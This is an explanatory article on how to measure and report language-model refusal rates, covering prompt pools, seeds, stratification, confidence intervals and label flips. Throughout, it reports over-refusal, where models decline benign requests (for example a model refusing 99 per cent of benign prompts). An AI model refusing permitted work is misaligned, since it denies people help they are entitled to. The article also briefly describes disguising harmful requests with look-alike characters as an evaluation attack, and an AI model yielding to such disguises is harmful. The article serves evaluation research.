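# Refusal rates of language models across prompt sets: variance, incomplete runs and statistical reporting

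## What refusal rates, prompt pools and seeds are

A language model is a program that writes text in answer to a prompt, which is a question or instruction from a user. Developers train most public models to decline some prompts, such as a request for help with making a poison. The refusal rate is the share of prompts in a given set that a model declines to answer. Researchers use it to compare models and to see whether a change, such as a new round of training, made a model more or less cautious.

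The formula is a plain proportion, and Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, write it this way:

refusal rate = number of refusals ÷ number of prompts

A model that refuses 30 prompts out of 40 has a refusal rate of 75 per cent. *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) calculates the rate by scoring each refusal as 1 and every other answer as 0, then taking the average. This gives the same result and makes it clear that a refusal rate is an average, with the uncertainty that any average has. If a tester puts each prompt to the model several times, the rate is the share of all answers that are refusals, so for 100 prompts asked five times each, the denominator is 500.

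The judge is the rule, classifier or other language model that decides which answers are refusals, and different judges disagree about some answers. The judge in *Path Drift in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) is a list of phrases such as "sorry" and "unable to assist". Many commercial models also sit behind separate filters that can block a prompt or an answer, so a tester has to decide whether to count those blocks as refusals. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), Jordan logged them separately from the refusals the models wrote. *UniSAFE* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that handle both images and text, adds the two together. The combined count describes what users encounter, but only the model's own refusals are evidence about its training.

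### Why testers use both harmful and benign prompts

A high refusal rate is desirable only on prompts that the model should refuse. Refusing a prompt that it should answer is an error that testers call over-refusal. Testers who measure the rate only on harmful prompts cannot distinguish a careful model from one that refuses everything.

In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave four small models 100 harmful requests and 100 benign requests on matching themes. Llama-3.1-8B refused 92 per cent of the harmful requests and 10 per cent of the benign ones. The researchers then replaced letters with look-alike characters, a common way of disguising a request, and put the result in a template that labelled it as encoded. The model then refused 99 per cent of both sets. It looks slightly safer on the harmful requests alone, but the difference between the two refusal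 rates, which Zhang and colleagues call the harm gap, fell from 82 percentage points to zero.

Training a model to refuse one kind of request can also make it refuse safe requests. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation, and its refusal rate on such requests rose from 9.47 to 84.75 per cent. Its refusal rate also rose from 2 to 74 per cent on the 250 safe prompts in the XSTest test set, which resemble unsafe ones.

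A model's over-refusal rate is also a poor guide to how often it gives harmful answers. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured both rates in 21 models and found a correlation of −0.032, which is practically none, though a sample this small could miss a moderate correlation. Individual cases are clearer evidence. Airavata, a model from India, refused 40.70 per cent of the benign prompts in one benchmark and still gave unsafe answers to 11.70 per cent of the toxic ones. Qwen-2.5-7B scored below 1 per cent on both measures.

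Developers also report the two sides separately. For its model Opus 5, the AI company Anthropic describes harmless responses to harmful requests and over-refusal on benign requests as distinct results. Developers sometimes accept over-refusal deliberately. Anthropic expects the filters around Fable 5.1 to keep blocking some benign uses because it chose a wide safety margin for a model with stronger hacking skills.

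### Why one minus the refusal rate is not the rate of harmful answers

If a model refuses 80 per cent of harmful prompts, it does not follow that it gives harmful answers to the other 20 per cent. Provided that no refusal also counts as harmful, the correct relation is

harmful share of all prompts = (1 − refusal rate) × harmful share of the answers that are not refusals

One minus the refusal rate equals the share of prompts that get harmful answers only when every answer that isn't a refusal is harmful. Anyanwu and colleagues found large gaps between the two. The model Aya 101 refused 5 per cent of their English prompts, and 63 per cent of its remaining answers were harmful, or 60 per cent of all prompts. Qwen3-32B, which understood 8 per cent of the same prompts in Yoruba, a West African language, refused only 1 per cent and gave harmful answers to only 1 per cent.

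An answer can be neither a refusal nor harmful, for example when the model misunderstands the prompt or gives only a partial answer. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, sorted the answers of Llama 3.1 8B to harmful prompts into 83.1 per cent refusals, 10.9 per cent partial answers with caveats and 5.9 per cent full compliance. One minus the refusal rate is 16.9 per cent, nearly three times the share of full compliance. A model may also reply at length with something safe, or try to help and get the chemistry wrong. For this reason, Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026), in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, report refusals separately from successful attacks. They warn that technical errors will give less protection as models improve.

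Even within one experiment, the refusal rate can change greatly while the rate of harmful answers stays nearly the same. Yusuf, Jiang and Park (2026), in *The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models*, tested a method that steers a model away from unsafe text while it writes. On one set of harmful prompts, LLaDA-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 87.4 to 6.6 per cent, while its rate of harmful answers fell only from 4.6 to 4.2 per cent. Subtracting the refusal rate from 100 to estimate harm would have given a rise from 12.6 to 93.4 per cent.

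Counting every non-refusal as harmful is less misleading in some settings. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) found that agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks over several steps, generally did real harm in the test environment when they did not refuse. The main exception was Llama-3.1-8B, which had the lowest task-completion scores of the models compared. Researchers need to label harm separately to know whether the shortcut is acceptable in a given test. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) uses a separate harm label, but that label also covers answers that only begin to comply or repeat the request.

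### Prompt pools and the several meanings of "seed"

A prompt pool is a set of test prompts drawn or written as one batch. Two pools are independent if they share no prompts and were drawn or written separately. Random samples from a single pool are not independent pools. *RAS* (2026), a study of refusal signals inside models, draws samples of various sizes from pools of 200 prompts and finds that the average varies less as the samples grow. This cannot show what average a newly written pool would have given.

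Refusal rates differ between prompt pools. López-Ávila and colleagues used two sets of harmful political prompts, one of 6,000 and an older one of 1,540 that covered different subtopics and did not control for length. Before any safety training, Qwen3-8B refused 9.47 per cent of the newer set and 13.18 per cent of the older. The gap reflects both how the sets were built and which prompts happened to end up in them.

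A seed is a number that starts a random number generator. With the same seed the generator produces the same sequence of "random" numbers, which lets another researcher repeat a random choice exactly. Papers on refusal use the word for three different random choices, and each deserves its own name:

- The generation seed fixes the random choices that a model makes while writing an answer. If only this seed changes, the same model answers the same prompts in different words, and some refusals may turn into compliance or the reverse.
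- The pool seed fixes which prompts a tester draws into a pool. If only this seed changes, the same model faces different prompts of the same kind.
- The training seed fixes the random choices made in training, such as the order of the examples. If only this seed changes, the recipe yields a slightly different model, which then answers the same prompts.

The same seed number can control different things in different studies. Larsen used 42 as a generation seed, running seeds 42 to 46 on the same 876 prompts. López-Ávila and colleagues used it as a training seed and found that over-refusal on XSTest differed by up to 8 percentage points between seeds 42 and 123. In *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (2025), which is not about refusal, 42 is one of five master seeds. Each master seed determines which 200 test items enter the sample, how the items are worded and what random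 choices the models make, so when a result changes between master seeds, nobody can tell which of these caused it.

Some studies separate the sources of variation. *What the Abstention Option Measures* (2026) compares models trained with different seeds and, separately, one model run with different generation seeds. *RefusalBench* (2026) includes one seed in each prompt's identifier and stores another with each answer.

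Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) show in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* how much the training seed can matter. They trained small models further on harmless data, once with each of five seeds, and counted how many of 440 unsafe requests each model fulfilled. In the most extreme case, the share was 73 per cent with one seed and 82 per cent with another, although the data and settings were the same. Some of that gap may come from the models also sampling the words of their answers at random.

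A fourth use of "seed" is in "seed prompt", which means a starting prompt from which people or models make others. This sense is unrelated to random numbers, but both senses can occur in one procedure. *RINI* (2026), a work from another field, uses "seeds" to mean prepared starting items. A fixed key puts 62 of them in order and a program takes the first 30, so the key determines which items are selected, as a pool seed would.

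### Refusal-rate curves

A condition is one setting under which a tester measures refusal. Testers often want to know how refusal changes with a condition, so they vary it in steps and plot the refusal rate against it. This plot is called a refusal-rate curve.

The horizontal axis is often training time. López-Ávila and colleagues saved a copy of their model, called a checkpoint, after each of up to 12 passes through the training data, and each checkpoint can be a point on the curve. Another common axis is steering strength. Steering means adding a fixed pattern to a model's internal activity while it writes, and the strength is the number the pattern is multiplied by. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) plots refusal on harmful prompts and over-refusal on benign ones against steering strength. Several steering patterns look almost identical at high strength but differ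 at moderate strength, so measuring only at high strength would have missed this difference. The axis can also be temperature, the setting that controls how much chance enters the choice of each next word. Larsen used four temperatures from 0 to 1.

The number of repeated requests can mean two things. A tester may repeat a request inside one conversation, where the earlier refusal is part of the model's input and can change its next answer. In Jordan's experiments, Opus 5 answered a set of requests 29.3 per cent of the time when asked directly and 65.8 per cent of the time after it had refused a larger version of the same request. Or the tester may start a new conversation each time. The expected refusal rate per answer then stays the same, but the chance of getting at least one harmful answer grows with every try. Lee and colleagues count an attack as successful if any of three tries yields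 a harmful answer, so their success rate is not comparable with a rate per answer.

Prompt pools are categories with no natural order, so a line joining their refusal rates on a graph would be meaningless.

### Standard error, confidence interval and variance component

Suppose that a model would refuse exactly half of all prompts of some kind, and a tester draws 100 of them at random. The count of refusals will seldom be exactly 50. It may be 46 or 53, purely by the luck of the draw. The standard error is the typical size of such a miss. For a refusal rate p from n prompts, drawn independently and asked once each, an estimate of it is

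standard error = √( p × (1 − p) ÷ n )

With a refusal rate of p = 0.5 and n = 100 prompts, the standard error is 0.05, or 5 percentage points. With 400 prompts it is 2.5 points, so halving the error takes four times as many prompts.

A 95% confidence interval is a range around the measured rate, calculated from the standard error. In the simplest version, it extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the measured rate, so a measured rate of 50% on 100 prompts has an interval from about 40% to 60%. If many testers repeated the whole procedure, each with new prompts, about 95 in 100 of their intervals would contain the true rate. This does not mean that 95 in 100 of their measured rates would fall inside the first tester's interval. The interval covers only the sources of chance variation included in the standard error, so if the standard error accounts only for the draw of prompts, the interval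 leaves out variation from the training seed.

Variance measures spread as the average squared distance from the mean. Its square root is the standard deviation, and the standard deviation of an estimate is called its standard error. When independent sources of chance add up in a result, their variances also add up, and each source's contribution is its variance component. For example, if the choice of prompt pool contributes 9 squared percentage points and everything else contributes 16, the total variance is 25 and the standard deviation is 5 points. Adding the standard deviations, 3 and 4, would incorrectly give 7.

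To estimate how much one source contributes to the variance, a researcher has to vary that source while holding the others fixed, or vary several in a planned pattern. Fraser and colleagues took the first approach by setting the temperature to 0, which removes the deliberate randomness from the answers and leaves the training seed as the main source of variation. In Jordan's study, most of the variance in how strongly an earlier refusal affected the answer was between test items, so adding items would have improved precision more than repeating the same ones.

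### An invented example

Imagine a tester with one model and four independent prompt pools, A to D. Each pool holds 100 harmful prompts of the same general kind. The tester puts every prompt to the model once, and one judge labels all the answers. The refusal rates in this invented example are:

| Pool | Prompts | Refusals | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 82 | 82% |
| B | 100 | 74 | 74% |
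| C | 100 | 88 | 88% |
| D | 100 | 76 | 76% |

The mean refusal rate is 80 per cent, and the highest and lowest pools differ by 14 points, although the model was the same throughout. The tester wants to make a claim about the model, perhaps that it refuses 80 per cent of harmful requests, with a margin of error. What can the tester conclude from these four figures?

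## Choosing the prompts and saying what they stand for

The tester with pools A to D can safely say that the model refused 320 of these 400 prompts. To make a claim about harmful requests in general, the tester has to generalize from these prompts to untested ones. That wider claim needs a larger margin of error and depends on where the prompts came from, so the tester should decide which claim to make before collecting any prompts.

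### These exact prompts, or all prompts like them

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST as AI 800-3, gives the two targets separate names. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the fixed set of questions in a test, and generalized accuracy is its performance on all potential questions similar to those in the test. The report is about right and wrong answers, but the distinction applies equally to refusals. A benchmark refusal rate describes the exact prompts tested, and a generalized refusal rate describes the population of prompts they represent.

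The share of refusals in the test is an estimate of both, but the uncertainty differs. Let pᵢ be the chance that the model refuses prompt i, and suppose that the tester puts each of n prompts to the model K times. Then

variance for these exact prompts = (average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)) ÷ (n × K)

variance for all prompts like them = the same amount + (variance of pᵢ between prompts) ÷ n

The extra term accounts for the fact that another draw of prompts would have included easier or harder ones. Repeating the same prompts does not reduce it. When K is 1, the longer expression equals p(1 − p) ÷ n, the square of the standard error given earlier. The familiar formula therefore applies to the generalized rate, and it usually overstates the uncertainty of a claim about the exact prompts.

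Suppose the model in the invented example always makes the same decision about a given prompt. Then its refusal rate on pool A is exactly 82 per cent, with no random error. As an estimate for similar prompts, 82 per cent has a standard error of 3.8 points, and a 95% interval extends about 7.5 points either side. If the model instead had an 82 per cent chance of refusing each prompt, the prompts would not differ in how likely they were to be refused, and the intervals for pool A and for similar prompts would have the same width.

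Real tests fall between these extremes, and you can't tell where from the average. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, gives an example from a reasoning benchmark. A group of models scored about 83 per cent both on word problems about tables and on judging logical arguments. On the table problems, the models were more consistent when asked the same question again than on the arguments, but their performance varied more from question to question. A tester who wanted to generalize would gain more from adding new table problems than from repeating the existing ones.

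NIST compared 22 models on three benchmarks and notes that two models can differ significantly on the fixed questions without differing significantly on the population of questions they represent. A developer who runs the same 100 prompts on every new checkpoint to catch changes on those prompts can use the narrower interval for the fixed questions, but someone choosing a model for the public needs the wider interval for the population.

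Generalizing a refusal rate also requires a population of prompts to generalize to. For a typical safety benchmark, that population is closer to whatever the same people would have written under the same instructions than to all harmful requests, because the prompts were not drawn at random from a list of all such requests. The statistics do not justify generalizing any further. *Validity*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, treats generalizing a score to differently worded items, other task formats and real use as a larger leap than generalizing it to more items drawn the same way. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that the true uncertainty about real-world behaviour is probably much larger than intervals calculated from benchmark prompts suggest, partly because real users' prompts need not resemble the benchmark's.

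### Random splits and independently written pools

Several pools are more informative than one, but how much more depends on how the tester obtained them. Suppose a program had split the 400 invented prompts at random from a single bank into pools A to D. Another random split would change the four rates, but their mean would still be 80 per cent if the model's decisions stayed the same, because the pools would contain the same 400 prompts. The differences between the pools would show only how much the refusal rate varies by chance from one draw of 100 prompts to another.

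If four teams wrote the pools separately, the results would depend on each team's habits as well as on luck. One team might write blunt one-line requests, while another might give every request a backstory. Beyer and colleagues point out that XSTest and AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, consist mainly of prompts with very repetitive structure and straightforward content. Random halves of AdvBench would share these traits, so close agreement between them would not show that the result holds for longer or less direct requests. The same is true of two batches from one generator, such as one language model used with one template.

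Taking each pool from a different published benchmark takes little work, but it changes the authors, the harms covered and the definition of harmful all at once. To test whether authorship itself matters, a tester can give several teams the same specification, with the same categories and the same number of prompts in each. If each team writes 200 prompts and the tester randomly splits each team's prompts into two pools, differences in refusal rate between pools from the same team reflect chance, while differences between teams reflect both chance and authorship.

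AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, has parts of both designs. Several suppliers wrote more than twice as many prompts as the benchmark needed. MLCommons then divided the prompts into a practice test and a hidden official test, as its *Robust Assessment Standard* describes. The benchmark measures how often models' answers break its rules, not how often models refuse, but the design would also work for refusals. If the division was random, the two halves have the same mix of authors, and a model that does much better on the practice half has probably been tuned to it. A comparison of one supplier's prompts with another's could show whether the suppliers' style matters, which a comparison of the halves cannot.

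MLCommons' main suppliers produced Hindi prompts by machine translation and with a lay understanding of Indian culture, so MLCommons asked Tattle Civic Tech, an Indian organisation, to write 1,000 prompts in each of two categories with social workers, journalists and psychologists. MLCommons' *continuous prompt stewardship* (2026) sets out a plan for staff, volunteers, members of the public and hired specialists to write future English prompts alongside the contracted suppliers, on the grounds that a more diverse group will write prompts that vary more in style, vocabulary and cultural framing.

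### Harm categories and the mix of prompts

Building a prompt pool starts with a list of the harms it should cover. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) uses 12 categories, from violent crimes and indiscriminate weapons to defamation, privacy and specialized advice. Each category needs a written definition, because developers disagree about what a model should refuse. AdvBench, for example, includes questions about drug-related conduct that is illegal in only some countries. Beyer and colleagues recommend keeping to content that most or all developers consider harmful, so that a test does not penalise a model for following its developer's policy.

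The next step is to stratify, which means fixing how many prompts come from each category. Without this, the mix can produce differences between pools all by itself. Suppose that the invented model refuses every request about weapons and exactly half of the requests to reproduce copyrighted text, and that the four pools contain only these two kinds:

| Pool | Weapons prompts | Copyright prompts | Refusals |
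|---|---|---|---|
| A | 64 | 36 | 64 + 18 = 82 |
| B | 48 | 52 | 48 + 26 = 74 |
| C | 76 | 24 | 76 + 12 = 88 |
| D | 52 | 48 | 52 + 24 = 76 |

This mix reproduces all four invented rates, even though the model refuses each kind of request at the same rate in every pool. If every pool had contained 60 weapons prompts and 40 copyright prompts, each would have given 80 per cent. A tester who has already run the prompts can get the same result by calculating a rate for each category and averaging the rates with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. The report should state the weights, since they are the tester's choice. Equal weights treat each harm as equally important, while weights taken from real traffic reflect what users send.

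The contrast between weapons and copyright in the table is exaggerated, but real refusal rates also differ by category. Larsen found the highest compliance, 45.9 per cent, on copyright requests, so a pool with more of them would have produced a lower refusal rate. However, Larsen's prompts had no category labels, so he assigned categories afterwards by searching for keywords. That left 292 of the 876 prompts in a category called "other", and only 15 in self-harm. With 15 prompts and a refusal rate of 50 per cent, the standard error is almost 13 percentage points. A tester who wants to report categories separately has to plan for enough prompts in each.

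Researchers sometimes change the mix of prompts on purpose. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2026), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, studied models that write out their reasoning before they answer, and needed prompts that the models would sometimes refuse and sometimes answer. Their main set of 1,946 prompts came from five benchmarks and already included borderline requests. Some models, GPT-OSS-20B in particular, refused so much of it that the researchers added 500 more borderline prompts for one analysis, because they could not learn what changes a model's decision if it always refused. Adding prompts this way also makes the overall refusal rate harder to interpret, since it may not match the rate on either set. With invented figures, a model that refused 90 per cent of the main set and 30 per cent of the additions would refuse 78 per cent of the two together.

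MLCommons' plans involve a similar trade-off. It plans to retire prompts that no longer distinguish between models and to check the balance of categories, difficulty and language after each change. The resulting set is good for ranking models, but its average is less suitable for estimating how often a model refuses ordinary harmful requests, because this process is most likely to remove the prompts that every model refuses.

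### Duplicates and paraphrases

A request that appears twice in a pool counts twice, and a request that appears in two pools makes them look more alike than independent pools would. Testers therefore need to check for duplicates within and between pools. Larsen converted all prompts to lower case, collapsed repeated spaces, and compared the texts with a program that scores similarity from 0 to 1. When two prompts scored 0.9 or higher, he kept only the first. Yamaguchi and colleagues removed prompts that appeared in more than one benchmark, which eliminated only 27 of their 1,973 prompts.

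Despite such a small loss, some of the remaining prompts may still be the same request in different words. In the set that Yamaguchi and colleagues kept, one prompt asks for a lesson in identity theft with stolen credit cards, and another for a tutorial on stealing personal information for fraud. Comparing spelling will not connect the two. Software that compares meaning can suggest such pairs, but a person has to decide whether they are one request or two.

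Paraphrases can be worth keeping because they show whether a refusal depends on the wording, but they need a shared label and should stay in one pool. Suppose a pool of 100 prompts consists of 20 requests in five wordings each, and the model treats all five wordings of a request alike. The pool then holds only 20 independent pieces of evidence. At a refusal rate of 80 per cent, the standard error is 8.9 points, but treating the 100 prompts as independent would give 4 points. Scattering the wordings over several pools would hide the problem, because every pool would test the same 20 requests and agreement between the pools would look like independent confirmation.

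### Benign prompts and matched sets

Over-refusal should be measured on a separate pool of benign prompts and reported as its own rate. The most informative benign prompts resemble harmful ones, so that a model cannot tell them apart by topic alone. One way to write them is to change a harmful prompt only as much as needed to make it benign. *MM-SafetyBench++*, a test set in *Evolving Contextual Safety in Multi-Modal Large Language Models via Inference-Time Self-Reflective Memory* (2026), pairs a request for tips on evading tax with one for legal ways to reduce it. The benign version should be clearly harmless. Beyer and colleagues approve of an XSTest question about stabbing a balloon, but criticise a prompt from another benchmark that asks for help writing a phishing-style email in order to learn the warning signs. A refusal of the phishing prompt may be an error or the developer's policy.

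*RefusalBench* extends the idea from pairs to triples. It contains 141 prompts about computational protein design, arranged in 47 sets of three. Within a set, the task stays the same and the target protein changes. In one set, the three prompts ask for a molecule that binds to a human protein, to a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium, and to a bacterial toxin that the US government controls. The benchmark's developers call these levels benign, borderline and dual-use, where dual-use means that the knowledge has both legitimate and harmful uses. They checked that prompt length did not differ significantly between levels and that no technical keyword appeared at only one level. The matching is still imperfect, because the benign and dual-use prompts in their published sample name different software and ask for different binding strengths.

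Across 19 models, refusal rose from level to level, so a set with more dual-use prompts would have given a higher overall rate. Rates differed far more between models than between levels, ranging from 0.1 to 94.6 per cent on the same prompts. The results section gives 0.6 to 94.9 per cent instead, apparently because it counts indirect refusals and leaves out empty or off-topic answers.

The harm gap here is the dual-use refusal rate minus the benign one. Because the triples are matched, the dual-use and benign prompts have nearly the same topics and tasks. Grok 4.20 had the largest gap, 78.7 points, although it ranked only seventh by overall refusal rate. The gap measures good judgement only if a model ought to refuse the dual-use prompts, which keep a legitimate research context. The developers therefore wrote another 15 prompts, these with no legitimate purpose, and gave each one to every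 model five times. Seven models refused all 75 times, and three refused only once. A low refusal rate on the main set is weak evidence that those three distinguish research from misuse, since they also answered almost all the plainly harmful prompts.

Anyone who divides a set like this into pools should keep each triple whole, for the same reason as with paraphrases.

### Familiar prompts and hidden ones

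Published prompts can end up in a model's training data. The model may then refuse a well-known prompt because it was trained on that text, yet answer a newly worded request for the same thing. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compared three sets of test prompts with the safety data used to train its models. The training data contained 196 of 1,000 prompts from BeaverTails, 185 of them word for word, but only 2 of 520 from AdvBench and 3 of 200 from the unsafe half of XSTest. The researchers removed the overlapping BeaverTails prompts before reporting results. Outside testers can seldom do this, because most developers do not publish their training data.

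Familiarity with a prompt does not necessarily raise the refusal rate. In one published scenario about insider trading, some models broke the rules more often on the original text than on much shorter rewordings. Rewordings of about the original length also produced more violations than the short ones, so length could explain part of the result, and a single scenario is a weak basis for generalizing. Testing for familiarity would require many published prompts, each paired with a new version that matches it in length, detail and seriousness.

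Keeping prompts hidden avoids the problem but makes the test less open. MLCommons has 12,000 practice prompts and 12,000 private ones for each language. It has released a tenth of the practice set openly and gives access to the rest on request. Only results from the official test, which uses the private prompts, may appear under its name. A hidden prompt still reaches the developer's servers whenever a tester sends it to a commercial model, unless a technical barrier prevents this. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a pilot that used such a barrier. The pilot ran a Gemini model on the test prompts inside a sealed computing environment, where Google could not see the prompts and the evaluators could not see the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work.

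Keeping prompts secret does not make a set more representative. AILuminate's safety test, for example, covers only single exchanges of one prompt and one answer, so neither its public half nor its secret half supports a claim about long conversations.

### A record of every prompt

Beyer and colleagues found evaluations that used as few as 40 prompts from larger sets, often with poor or no documentation of how the prompts were selected. A usable record lists each prompt's exact text, source and version, author or generator, category, paraphrase group and pool. If a program drew the pools, the record also needs the pool seed.

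A description of the prompts should also include the system prompt, the standing instruction that a model receives before the user's message. *RefusalBench* tested four alternative system prompts on 36 of its prompts and five models. Changing the system prompt moved the refusal rates of the two Anthropic models by at most 6.7 points, and those of the other three by between 26.7 and 86.7 points.

Testers can publish hashes of prompts that they have to keep secret, as the RefusalBench developers did for their 15 clearly harmful ones. A hash is a short code calculated from a text, and changing even one character of the text gives a different code. A researcher who later gets the prompts through an approved channel can therefore confirm that they are the same. The developers also froze the main prompts before running any model, so they could not drop inconvenient ones after seeing the results.

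Larsen's study shows why the source of each prompt needs recording as carefully as its text. The December 2025 version gives BeaverTails as the source of all 876 prompts, but the October 2026 version attributes 491 to AdvBench and the other 385 to HarmBench, another set of harmful requests. The later version lists BeaverTails among the sets on which models might behave differently, so readers of the earlier version would have applied the findings to the wrong population of prompts. They would also have considered the wrong set's overlap with training data, which in *Similar Models Learn Differently* was about 20 per cent for BeaverTails and 0.4 per cent for AdvBench. With a source and a hash beside every prompt, anyone could have compared the list with the public benchmark files and found the mistake.

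## Asking each prompt again and putting an interval on one pool

Suppose the tester puts the prompts in pool A to the same model again the next day, using the same judge. The model may now refuse 80 or 85 prompts instead of 82, because some labels have flipped. Flips can make a single prompt's label unreliable but still add little uncertainty to the pool's refusal rate. An interval for that rate has to account for both the flips and the choice of prompts.

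### How often labels flip

In the October 2026 version of his study, Larsen sent each of 876 harmful prompts 20 times to each of four models, using five generation seeds at each of four temperatures, for a total of 70,080 answers. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each answer as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Larsen counted a prompt as flipped if its labels were not all the same. The table gives the percentage of prompts that flipped among the five answers at each temperature, and among all 20 answers.

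| Model | Temperature 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 | All 20 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9 | 9.9 | 11.3 | 12.6 | 18.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1 | 12.7 | 17.2 | 23.6 | 27.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2 | 15.4 | 20.1 | 22.8 | 26.3 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0 | 17.6 | 18.6 | 18.4 | 27.7 |

On average, 7.8 per cent of prompts flipped at temperature 0 and 19.4 per cent at temperature 1. Llama's flip rate more than quadrupled, while Qwen 3's hardly changed above a temperature of 0.3. Qwen 3 had the highest refusal rate of the four models, 92.5 per cent, and also the highest flip rate over all 20 answers, so a model that refuses more often is not necessarily more consistent.

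The last column is higher partly because 20 answers are more likely than five to include one that differs from the rest. If a model refuses a prompt 95 per cent of the time, five answers will include a flip about 23 per cent of the time, and 20 answers about 64 per cent of the time. Flip rates from studies with different numbers of repeats are therefore not comparable.

Many of these flips also do not affect a refusal rate, because they are changes between partial and full compliance. When Larsen merged those two labels, leaving only refusal and non-refusal, the average flip rate over all 20 answers fell from 24.9 to 17.8 per cent. Some of the remaining flips come from the judge labelling identical texts differently.

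Larsen also checked how often a single answer from Llama had the same label as the majority of the five answers at that temperature, this time with a larger Llama model as the judge. Agreement was 98.7 per cent at temperature 0, 95.1 per cent at 0.3, 92.8 per cent at 0.7 and 90.3 per cent at 1.0. Taking the majority of three answers raised agreement at temperature 1.0 to 94.8 per cent. These figures are all somewhat too high as predictions for a new answer, because the answers being checked also helped decide the majority, and checking all five would always give 100 per cent agreement.

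The instability is concentrated in certain kinds of request. Larsen called a prompt unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 answers shared the most common label. That was true of 89.3 per cent of the 112 copyright requests, 22 per cent of the 118 hacking requests and none of the 15 about self-harm. One request for copyrighted text got two refusals, 11 partial answers and seven full ones. Larsen suggests that the model is uncertain whether reproducing such text is harmful. A pool without copyright requests would probably have shown far fewer flips, so a flip rate depends on the mix of categories, as a refusal rate does.

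### Why the average moves less than the labels

In another invented pool of 100 prompts, the model always refuses 72, never refuses 12, and refuses each of the other 16 with a probability of one half. The expected refusal rate is 72 + 8 = 80 per cent.

If the tester runs this pool five times, about 15 of the 16 borderline prompts will flip at least once, a flip rate of 15 per cent. About eight labels will differ between any two runs, but most of these changes cancel because some prompts change from refusal to compliance and others change the opposite way. The standard deviation of the number of refusals from run to run is √(16 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 2 prompts, or 2 percentage points in the refusal rate.

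A larger pool makes the rate steadier still. Larsen warns that testers who use different seeds could reach contradictory conclusions about the same model, but his own figures suggest that this is unlikely for an average over 876 prompts. At temperature 1, 23.6 per cent of Llama's prompts flipped. Even if all of them had split three to two, the most even split possible with five answers, the flips would add a standard error of only about 0.9 percentage points to one run's refusal rate. That might reverse the order of two models with nearly equal rates, but it would not make a model that refuses 80 per cent of the prompts look like one that refuses 70 per cent.

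Larsen's agreement figures instead concern whether one answer is enough to label one prompt. A tester needs repeats to make a reliable list of the prompts a model fails on, and to estimate what a persistent attacker could get. Among the 454 combinations of prompt and model with at least one fully compliant answer, the median expected number of tries before the first such answer was two, which cannot be worked out from an average refusal rate, however stable.

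### Why runs differ at temperature 0

At temperature 0 the model always takes the next word with the highest score, so the generation seed doesn't affect the choice. Larsen's five seeds at that setting are therefore five repeats, which should produce identical texts. But Llama gave five identical texts for 73.4 per cent of the prompts, and Qwen 2.5 for only 17.6 per cent.

The cause lies in how computers add. A model's score for each word is the result of a very large number of additions, and a computer stores each intermediate result with a limited number of digits. The rounding depends on the order of the additions. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, gives an extreme example:

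(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

In the upper line, the 0.1 disappears because the computer cannot store it alongside such a large number.

The order changes because servers process several requests together, as a batch, and the software may divide up the additions differently when the batch changes. In an analysis quoted by Willison (2025), Thinking Machines Lab concludes that the main cause is varying server load, which changes the batch size. The lab rejects the popular explanation that the main cause is parallel processors finishing in an unpredictable order. The same request can therefore get slightly different scores depending on how many other people are using the service.

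The differences are usually too small to matter. But if two words are almost tied for the highest score, a tiny change can reverse their order, and every later word then depends on a different earlier one. For a borderline request, this can turn a refusal into compliance.

In the supplement to *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang and colleagues report four to eight repeats per model at temperature 0. Between runs, 12 to 58 per cent of the answers were identical, but only 1.0 to 4.3 per cent of the refusal labels flipped. Flips in one direction largely cancelled flips in the other. In nine repeated conditions using training checkpoints of the model Tülu 3, the refusal rate on harmful prompts moved by at most 2 percentage points. The harm gap, which combines two refusal rates, moved by 1 to 6 points over the full set of repeats. Zhang and colleagues caution that the flips may not cancel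 in other conditions.

Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, tested the effect of batching more directly by running the same prompts at temperature 0 in batches of different sizes on three small models. Automatic scoring flagged many changes of label, but when a reviewer read 63 of them, only 17 were real changes in behaviour. The rest were scoring errors, such as mistaking a reworded refusal for an answer. After correcting for these errors, Kadadekar estimates that about 0.16 per cent of labels flip. The estimate is rough because only one person did the checking. It is much lower than the range Zhang and colleagues reported, but they used different models and prompts and did not correct their flips by hand.

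Kadadekar then reran 55 cases whose labels had changed before, using one type of graphics processor. With the standard version of vLLM, a common program for running language models, 22 of the 55 labels flipped. With a setting that makes the calculations independent of the batch, none of the labels or generated texts changed, so labelling errors cannot explain the result. This is good evidence that batching caused these particular flips. The test does not measure how common flips are, because Kadadekar chose cases already known to be unstable, and it covers only one version of the software.

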